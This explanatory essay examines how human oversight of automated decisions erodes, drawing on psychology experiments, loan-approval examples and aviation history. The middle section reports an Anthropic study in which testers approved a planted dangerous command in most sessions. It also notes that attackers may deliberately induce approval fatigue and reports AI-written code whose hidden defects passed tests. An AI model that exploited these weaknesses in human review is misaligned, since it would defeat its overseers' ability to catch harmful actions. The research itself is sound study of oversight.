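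The gradual group cheated at about twice the rate of the others. Students offered $2.50 throughout also had three chances to cheat, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. Welsh and colleagues think that people find it easy to excuse a theft of 25 cents and then apply the same excuse to larger sums. In one experiment they prevented the cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat.

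*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite pattern for bribery. In the first experiment, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for a contract worth $120,000. Some players could invite the official who awarded the contract on a private vacation, which guaranteed them an advantage in the remaining rounds. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the remaining rounds, and later add the vacation. The two routes cost the same overall, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*.

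The odds of severe bribery in this experiment were 4.82 times higher when players could commit it at once than when they reached it gradually, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. If 20% of the gradual group had offered the vacation, for example, that odds ratio would mean that about 55% of the abrupt group did. Three more experiments gave similar results, including one in which players earned real money and one in which every player was a real person. Participants in all four experiments rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery.

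Köbis and colleagues suspected that people find a single bad act easier to justify than a series of them. A simpler reason may be that the gradual route requires two decisions, and a player can stop at either. Suppose, similarly, that a bank's plan to automate its lending needs five separate approvals, each with an independent 80% chance of passing. The plan has only a 33% chance of passing all five, so its supporters would do better with a single proposal that had a 40% chance. Splitting the plan into steps works better when each step is nearly certain to pass. At 95% per step, all five pass 77% of the time.

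The penny-jar and bribery results may differ because observers and actors face different tasks. An observer can accept gradual change just by failing to notice it, but someone who bribes has to choose each bribe knowingly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Welsh's students were acting for themselves and still slid into misconduct.

Another difference, which may matter more, is that Köbis's players had to offer an unmistakable bribe and then decide to offer a bigger one, while Welsh's students claimed answers they hadn't earned in every round as the experimenters raised the stakes. A loan officer who keeps clicking "approve" without reading the file while the bank raises the size of the loans is in the students' position. The manager who decides to raise the limit is closer to Köbis's players. If the comparison holds, managers might automate in large steps when a good opportunity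 comes along, even as their officers gradually come to approve larger loans unread.

Customers, journalists and regulators are in the watchdog's position. They may overlook a change because it is gradual, but Bazerman has disowned the experiment that tested this idea most directly.

### When the clear cases become rare

People's standards can also shift because the mix of cases they see changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After the first 200, they made blue dots rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue.

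In the last of the seven experiments, 84 students played members of an ethics board and judged 240 short research proposals. A third of the proposals were unethical at first, but for half of the students that share then fell to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. In one such proposal, researchers would give people a plant, tell them that it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching.

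This is the reverse of getting used to something. If banks and regulators end the worst automated decisions, people may start objecting to milder ones they used to tolerate. Customers who no longer hear of programs refusing loans over a typing error might start to resent a program setting their credit limit. Complaints about automation could then rise while the practice improves.

The effect also works in the other direction. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. If troubling delegations become more common, people might stop counting the borderline ones as troubling, as the erosion account predicts. However, Levari and colleagues ran this version only with dots, so applying it to moral judgments is a guess.

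In another variation, blue dots became rare suddenly for some participants and slowly for others, and both groups widened their idea of blue. The change didn't have to be gradual, because the mix of recent cases was enough to shift the standard. In a further variation, the researchers told participants to keep their standard constant and offered some of them money for doing so, but the standard still shifted. A bank therefore can't rely on asking its reviewers to keep to the original standard.

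Earlier research had usually found that people report too few rare targets. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) contrasts this with Levari and colleagues' finding, and cites work by Lyu and colleagues showing that feedback can determine which of the two effects occurs. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they were told after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to report disease as it became rarer. Without feedback, they widened the category slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), confirms that feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets.

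Whether people get feedback depends on what they are judging. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of people who check for fake IDs, points out that security staff can't get feedback on every case, because if the right answers were already known, nobody would need screeners. Someone judging whether a machine ought to have made a decision gets no feedback at all, because there is no set of correct answers to check against. These conditions resemble those in Levari's experiments. A loan officer looking for a program's rare mistakes gets some feedback, because bad loans eventually default. The public could therefore object to more and more of a bank's automated decisions while its loan officers catch fewer and fewer errors.

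### From common to approved

The erosion account also depends on people changing their minds about what is right after practice has changed. People who break rules often cite what everyone else does. In *Exploring the path to corruption* (2023), participants who had engaged in bribery most often explained it as common practice. Those who had applied administrative procedures incorrectly most often said they did not consider their behaviour corrupt.

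In nine experiments, Lindström and colleagues (2018) varied how common generous and selfish acts were. Participants judged both kinds of act as more moral when they were common than when they were rare. Lindström and colleagues call this tendency the "common is moral" heuristic. They also simulated populations whose members follow this rule, and the simulations produced both long periods of stability and sudden changes.

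An invented example shows how one rule can produce years of stability and then rapid change. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers, and ten of them approve a program's recommendations without reading the files. Another 30 would think this acceptable once at least 20 colleagues did it, and the remaining 60 once at least 40 did. Nothing changes for years, because ten is too few to persuade anyone. Then ten of the strictest officers retire, and their replacements skip the reading from the start. Now 20 officers skip it, so the group of 30 joins them. That makes 50, which is enough to persuade the rest.

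A sudden shift in opinion can therefore have a small, unplanned cause, and doesn't prove that anyone openly decided on the change. A norm can also look secure for years when a few retirements would be enough to make it collapse.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, looked more closely at which beliefs change. They ran six studies with 2,671 people, and in five of them they measured opinions before and after giving new information. Participants read about behaviour such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a colleague's lunch, and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. After some trivia questions, they read the same stories again, but were now told that either 80% or 20% of the people present were doing it. The table gives the average changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small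 and 0.8 large.

| Rating | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Other people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people consider it moral | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| The participant considers it moral | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| The participant would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that most people did something greatly changed participants' beliefs about what others approve of, but on average it did not change their own moral judgment. The experiment therefore did not produce the change in moral judgment that the erosion account depends on.

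That belief could be enough to silence people. Suppose most of a bank's officers privately think a person should read every application, but each assumes the others no longer care. When the bank widens the range of applications decided automatically, none of them objects, and each takes the others' silence as further proof. The norm then has no effect, although the officers still hold it privately and would reveal it in an anonymous survey. It might recover quickly if they learned what their colleagues thought.

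The effects varied by kind of behaviour. Participants came to see breaches of convention and fairness as somewhat more moral after learning that they were common, but they did not come to see harmful acts as more moral. The information also changed what people said they would do by about 11 points more for conventions than for harms. This suggests that if people regard an officer's signature on a loan as a convention, they will give it up fairly easily once other banks have, but that they will be slower to accept a machine decision they regard as harming someone.

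Applying these findings to delegation takes some guesswork. The experiments used dots, bribes, pennies and stolen lunches, and almost none of this research involved handing a decision to a machine. Most of the behaviour studied was also plainly wrong or rude, whereas people disagree about whether automated lending is wrong. Deutchman and colleagues recruited participants online and recorded what they said they would do, not what they did.

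The experiments also covered much less time than change in a real organization does. A session in Deutchman's studies took between 5 and 26 minutes, so participants could easily remember where they had started. Over 20 years, a bank loses most of the people who remember the old practice. The experiments may therefore understate creeping normalization. They may also overstate it, because participants working alone have no union, newspaper or auditor to point out how much has changed.

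Outside the laboratory, the link between common and approved behaviour is strong. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common people think a behaviour is and how appropriate they find it, across 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. This correlation doesn't show which comes first, since people also tend to do what they think is appropriate.

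Norms can also change because someone makes a good argument. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) draws on moral argument theory, which assumes that people revise a judgment when they hear an argument that resonates with them, and that arguments about harm and fairness change judgments more reliably than appeals to tradition. On this theory, "The program turns away fewer people who would have repaid a loan" should usually win over "A person has always decided", because the first is about harm and fairness and the second appeals to tradition.

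The two accounts lead to different predictions about lending. If people approve of whatever is common, approval should follow the share of loans that programs decide, even where the programs are no better than loan officers. If arguments persuade them instead, approval should rise first where programs have the better record, possibly while most banks still rely on officers.

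## Experiments on people who supervise machines over many trials

Suppose a loan officer overrides a program on one file in ten in January and one in fifty in June, although the program makes mistakes as often as before. The officer may be tired from handling more files a day, may have seen the program do well for months and concluded that most checks aren't worth the time, or may have come to believe that the decision is the program's to make. The override rate would be the same in each case, but only the last would erode the human-authority norm. Experiments on people who supervise machines have mostly measured attention and trust, over minutes or hours.

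### Steady machines and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency. Forty people flew a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

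After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people supervising one whose reliability changed. Both groups had worked equally long, so tiredness can't explain the gap. Perhaps the first group settled on how much checking the routine needed, while the second had to keep revising their estimate.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on other work competing for their attention. A loan officer who only checked a program's decisions might check them well, but a bank that automates to save money will probably give that officer other things to do.

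Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reached the same conclusion about competing tasks. It found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. The review also found that automation bias leads people to miss problems because the system didn't flag them, or to follow wrong recommendations. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A bank therefore can't count on senior officers, a warning to be careful, or a second signature to solve the problem.

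### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued that good automation makes the remaining human job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand, so operators are left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine.

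Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running, but skills fade without use. When an experienced operator adjusts a process, the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

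Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The sessions in the 1993 experiment ended at half an hour, so participants who only monitored may have stopped before their attention failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

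If a company installed a computer because it decides better than its staff, the staff have no better standard for judging its decisions. They can only ask whether a result seems acceptable. In lending, a loan officer can spot an applicant whose recorded age is 140, but can't easily tell whether a score of 640 should have been 660.

Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which later operators won't have. If so, a bank that tests human review in its first year of automation will get an unusually good result, because the officers in the test will have decided thousands of loans themselves, while later officers will only have reviewed the system's decisions.

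*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that draws on a few studies, and one of its examples doesn't fit the idea that operators become complacent. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge thought these workers valued their skill because it gave them status and assured them that they could take over.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

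Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of supervision. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and in its manual mode it asks the user to approve its actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

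The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. A second opinion would have been most useful on the commands that the check missed, but the testers caught only 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. This is presumably because the testers and the check both tended to catch the more obvious dangers.

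Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose the timing at random, the late group may include more testers who click through requests quickly, because they reach their fiftieth request sooner.

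Even early in a session, however, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so tiredness can account for only a small part of the failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider "approval fatigue" a core weakness of approval requests, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately. The term does not describe the mistakes that testers made while they were still fresh.

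Anthropic sells the product, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command couldn't harm anything of theirs. They might have read the requests more carefully in their own projects, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful. Catch rates don't count the safe commands that each reviewer stops, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

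### Losing trust and getting it back

Research on algorithm aversion seems to show the opposite. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. They first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, how their own forecasts did, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

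Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They concluded that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a bank's officers might abandon a good scoring program after a few bad loans but forgive a colleague who made more.

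Other experiments found the reverse. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, although this preference is weaker among experts and among people comparing an algorithm's estimate with their own. The two findings are compatible if people trust a machine at first and lose that trust when they see it fail.

In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), being able to adjust a forecast lets users correct what they see as errors and gives them a stronger sense of control. A bank could use this to win over reluctant officers by letting them move a score by a few points, which would leave nearly all of the decision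 with the program. The effect may not be dependable, however. Kilburn and Jackson's conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (2025), reports that letting people customize a decision aid made no significant difference to trust, and that earlier experience with such aids lowered it.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found across five studies with 1,167 participants that people used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning.

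Most of this research measures a single choice, whereas officers meet the same program every day. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people forecast river levels over ten rounds, with advice that they attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Both sources gave identical numbers. The researchers measured how far participants moved toward the advice:

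weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| ÷ |advice − first forecast|

In an experiment with 87 people, the advice in round one was so bad that following it cost a participant 30% of their starting money. Afterwards, use of the algorithm did not fall more than use of the expert, and over the remaining rounds it rose more. The average weight given to advice was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert. A weight of 0.4 means that someone who first says 200 cm and then hears 300 cm settles on 240 cm. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest aversion effect, but it suggests that one early mistake need not put people off for long.

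That recovery was reasonable because the later advice was good and participants saw the true water level after every round. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such feedback. Participants answered two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for one of the answers. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

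When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The questions were hard, with a separate group of students averaging 47% on them, so participants had little knowledge to check the assistant's answers against, less than an experienced loan officer would have.

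Participants also relied on the assistant heavily from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. In a fourth experiment, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%). If officers behave the same way, a bank can get them to follow a program without years of gradual exposure, as long as it leaves out the feedback that would make them stop.

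Feedback can mislead people too. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, a series of five studies with 1,351 people, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. For instance, a program might earn the bank $100 more than an officer would on 99 loans out of 100 and lose $20,000 more on the other one. An officer would see the program do better almost every time, even though it would leave the bank about $10,000 worse off per hundred loans.

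People who know their work well can rely on machines more selectively. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 expert players of a question-answering game work with AI agents in 24 competitive matches. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Players failed to use a correct suggestion in 3.7% of the cases where it would have helped, and followed misleading ones 1.5% of the time. They had chosen to compete, and a wrong answer could lose them the match.

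Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform were less likely to follow the software's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. They also tended to imitate other drivers, so their resistance wasn't purely a judgment about the software.

### How people decide when to check

*Looks Fine to Me* is based on interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. How carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One would not directly use the AI's output for high-priority work but accepted it readily when little was at stake. Another checked at first and then stopped "once I know it is doing a good job". Several chose not to check,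 much like the rational superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The same researchers then watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the task's tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix the defect, so they would have had little reason to ask for help.

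Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so inattention wasn't the main cause. But in only 35 did their checks produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. Many reran an example that already worked, or asked the agent to check its own code. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not. Similarly, a loan officer who can't tell what would make a loan go wrong may spend ten minutes on a file without learning anything from it.

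Participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement also fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people adjust when they learn how the machine has done. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, did worse as their sessions went on.

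The benefit of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the result is suggestive at best. If it holds up, an occasional obvious mistake by a lending program will make officers more careful for only a file or two.

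### Tiredness, trust and who ought to decide

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. They propose measuring several effects separately. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose loan officers judge 80% of files correctly if they have never used a program, 90% the first time they use one, and 86% after using it on every file for months. If the program then breaks down, these experienced users judge only 74% correctly.

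- The immediate effect of the program is +10 points (90 minus 80).
- The habituation effect, which comes from having used it repeatedly, is −4 points (86 minus 90).
- The global effect is the sum of these two, +6 points (86 minus 80).
- The skilling effect, which appears when officers lose the program, is −6 points (74 minus 80).

A trial that compared only long-term users with non-users would show a gain of 6 points, but not the decline or the lost skill. Wang and Baiocchi suggest measuring all four effects by having some people always use the algorithm, some never use it, and others start or stop at staggered times.

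A habituation effect can have different causes. If officers check carefully every morning and carelessly every evening, they are probably tired. If they still check little after a holiday, but check more when the program makes more errors, their checking depends on trust, which is justified as long as it matches the program's actual record. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, which could relieve tiredness and counter the effects of long exposure. They also recommend regular practice without AI to maintain skills.

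Anthropic's experiment measured a decline in checking within a session, from a rate that was already low at the start. The 1993 simulator experiment measured how people divide their attention, also within sessions. Dietvorst, Leffrang, Jones and their colleagues measured trust, but over a few rounds rather than the weeks an officer takes to get to know a program. The 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described trust in everyday use, but only from memory.

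These experiments measure errors caught, advice taken and confidence, but not beliefs about who ought to decide. A participant who picks the model's forecasts to earn a larger bonus may still think that people should choose a university's students. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) comes closer to the question of who ought to decide by studying how users trade control over a decision against a better outcome, which treats control as something people may value for its own sake.

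A long trial could measure the belief directly by asking loan officers, in January and again in June, whether a program that makes exactly as many mistakes as they do should decide loans alone. Because the question holds accuracy equal, greater trust in the program would not be a reason to change their answer. An officer who said no in January and yes in June would have changed their mind about who should have authority, even if they still read every file.

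## The airliner cockpit, from autopilot to the two-pilot crew

Airline pilots have supervised machines for far longer than any experiment lasts. Autopilots held aircraft on course decades ago, and by 1981 some airliners could land themselves. A photograph in FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots held their hands over the controls.

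Machines have taken over much more of the flying than the size of the crew suggests. People fought over crew size in hearings, strikes and arbitration, which left a record of who decided what. Pilots also came to fly by hand less often, but that change caused much less argument.

### The third seat

In 1931 most American airliners flew with a single pilot, and crews grew before they later shrank. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) dates the main steps that followed.

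| Year | Change in the United States | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Larger airliners must carry a copilot | Federal regulators |
| 1948 | Airliners over 80,000 pounds must carry a flight engineer as well | Civil Aeronautics Board, after hearings |
| 1965 | For new designs, a test of the crew's workload replaces the weight limit | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| 1970 | United must fly its Boeing 737s with three people, though the FAA had certified the aircraft for two | Federal arbitrators |
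| 1971 | Aloha may fly its 737s with two | A federal arbitrator |
| 1976 | Frontier drops the third pilot from its 737s | The airline and its pilots, by contract |
| 1979 | Wien drops the third pilot, after a strike that began in 1977 | A presidential emergency board |
| 1981 | Two people are enough for the new generation of jets | A presidential task force |

The 1948 rule followed a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), argued alongside the flight engineers that heavier traffic, complicated engines and constant radio work were exhausting pilots. The airlines replied that the engineer's old duties, such as repairing aircraft at remote airfields, no longer existed on domestic routes. The regulator sided with the unions. Seventeen years later its successor, the FAA, dropped the weight limit and approved two jet models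 for two-person crews.

By 1980 the argument over crew size was about automation. When the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for a two-pilot crew, ALPA objected that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often gave the crew more work. ALPA also wanted a third crew member to look out for other aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines answered that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the other two.

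President Reagan appointed three experts to settle the matter, under an agreement with the union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981). They held ten days of public hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights. They concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, and that safety did not justify adding a third.

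The evidence was less decisive than the task force's verdict. Boeing had analysed accidents and found that jets with two-person crews had a better record than those with three, but a critic at Western Airlines complained that Boeing had chosen which accidents to count in a way that favoured two-person crews. A study by United and ALPA had found that the third crew member spotted significantly more traffic and more missed procedures. The task force did its own analysis and judged the two-person record at least as good as the three-person one.

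It also pointed out that American scheduled airlines had carried passengers on more than four million flights in 1980 without a fatal accident, and that aircraft with two-person crews had made 42% of the departures, or about 1.7 million. If such aircraft had an average of one fatal crash per million departures, they would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of completing that many without a fatal crash. Accident rates had fallen sharply since the 1960s as jets with two-person crews became common, though McLucas and colleagues were careful not to claim that the smaller crews had caused the decline.

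Among the pilots interviewed, those used to crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those who flew in crews of two tended to think they were. Each group was judging from its own experience, as the theory of creeping normalization would predict.

The certification method had a similar weakness. The only generally accepted way to measure a crew's workload was to compare a new design with earlier ones. The FAA had compared the DC-9-80 with the previous model in the same series, so small increases in workload could have added up from one model to the next. McLucas and colleagues did not find that this had happened, and they also had the accident record as a check that didn't depend on the previous model.

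Australian airlines took their new Airbus A310s and Boeing 767s with three-person cockpits while much of the world was moving to two-person crews, according to Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three*. In the United States, the dispute had lasted long enough for the FAA to publish a history of it, *The third man* (Komons, 1987).

Machines replaced the flight engineer, taking over work such as watching the engines and the fuel, but the captain still made the decisions. Someone could therefore accept the change and still believe that a human must command an airliner.

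### When the machine outranks the controller

Collision avoidance is a clearer case of lost authority, because a machine's instruction overrides a person's. The equipment, called ACAS or TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If another aircraft gets dangerously close, the equipment issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds before the two would be nearest each other. When both aircraft have the equipment, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

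On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft noticed this late and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's collision-avoidance unit then issued a command to climb, but the crew kept descending, as the controller had instructed. The Boeing's unit issued a command to descend, and its crew obeyed. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after that command, killing all 71 people on board.

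In BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), German investigators blamed the rules as well as the people, calling the international and national regulations on the equipment incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots could find support for following either the machine or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had circulated training guidance in 1997 that pilots should follow the machine if it conflicted with the controller. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter sent to governments eight weeks after the crash, repeated that guidance. But a contributor to FlightGlobal argued that ICAO's existing rules put the controller first, because the equipment was only a last resort.

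In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had already come within about 10 metres of each other after one pilot, whose Boeing 747 a controller had cleared to descend, ignored the collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. FlightGlobal reports that Japan then reversed its advice to pilots and told them to follow the system.

ICAO then consulted its member states on a clearer rule. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) records wide support among them, and ICAO's council approved the change in 2003. The new text, in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense* notes that only a few warnings, also automated,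 take priority over the advisory, such as an alarm that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The same text preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to avoid a collision. Formally, then, only the controller lost authority. But a pilot has seconds to decide and needs a safety reason to refuse the machine's instruction, so in practice pilots follow it in most such encounters.

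This rule makes sense even if machines have no better judgment than people. A controller on the ground may not know that the machine has issued an instruction, and a pilot who overrules it, however sensibly, may turn into the path of another pilot who is obeying. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a later encounter in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to climb while the machine's instruction was to descend. Both crews followed their machines' instructions, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically.

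This decision was made openly, with a date, a consultation and a published reason. It came only after a disaster and a near miss, although the advice to follow the machine was already five years old. Some pilots and countries had not adopted that advice, and the crash led to a rule that applied to everyone.

The BFU also found that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. This looks more like creeping change. Nobody had openly decided that one controller was enough, and the arrangement had presumably seemed to work until July 2002. On the night of the crash, one controller was handling the traffic alone.

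### Flying by hand

The rules on crew size don't determine how much flying the crew does. As autopilots improved, pilots had fewer reasons to fly by hand, and safety investigators began to ask whether they were still able to.

The best-known case is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stopped producing enough lift, and the crew never recovered. The aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

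An A330's computers normally block commands that would cause this kind of stall. This is a stronger form of delegation than an autopilot, because a pilot can't simply take over and do what the computers block. But the protection needs reliable airspeed readings, and it stopped working when those readings failed. The crew therefore had to fly by hand at high altitude, in the dark, without a safeguard they normally had, which was one of the ironies of automation that Bainbridge described.

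French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they may never have had the skill, rather than having lost it.

A simulator experiment can separate pilots' manual skills from their mental ones better than one accident can. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this holds generally, more hand-flying alone may not restore the skills pilots are losing.

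The FAA nevertheless advised airlines in January 2013 to encourage flying by hand when conditions allowed, because pilots' ability to do so might be fading. It did not ask airlines to give up automation. Such advice is unusual among industries in which machines have taken over decisions.

These problems are consistent with the long improvement in airline safety, because automation can prevent many ordinary accidents while leaving pilots less prepared for the rare flight on which it fails. If automation cuts crashes from ten to two for a given amount of flying, and one of those two happens because the pilots are out of practice, passengers are still much safer than before, but that crash is still worth trying to prevent. The falling accident rate can't show how many of the remaining accidents happen for this reason.

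Some evidence suggests that people still matter most on unusual flights. Werfelman (2018) reports that NASA researchers compared several crew arrangements and concluded that human pilots were critical to recovering from abnormal conditions, even when a pilot was flying alone.

### One pilot awake

Airbus and Dassault have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner in cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ruled out fully single-pilot airliners by 2030, but was considering solo cruise from as early as 2027, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). Two pilots would still be in the cockpit for take-off and landing.

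European rules already let one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, and a pilot is also alone whenever the other goes to the toilet. Under the proposal, the solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, roughly three times the longest controlled rest allowed today. This would also depart from the principle that two pilots fly the aircraft together.

EASA commissioned a study of whether the plan could be as safe as current practice. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments, and found several problems.

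- In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had subtly become incapacitated. No available instrument detects every form of incapacitation as reliably as a colleague does.
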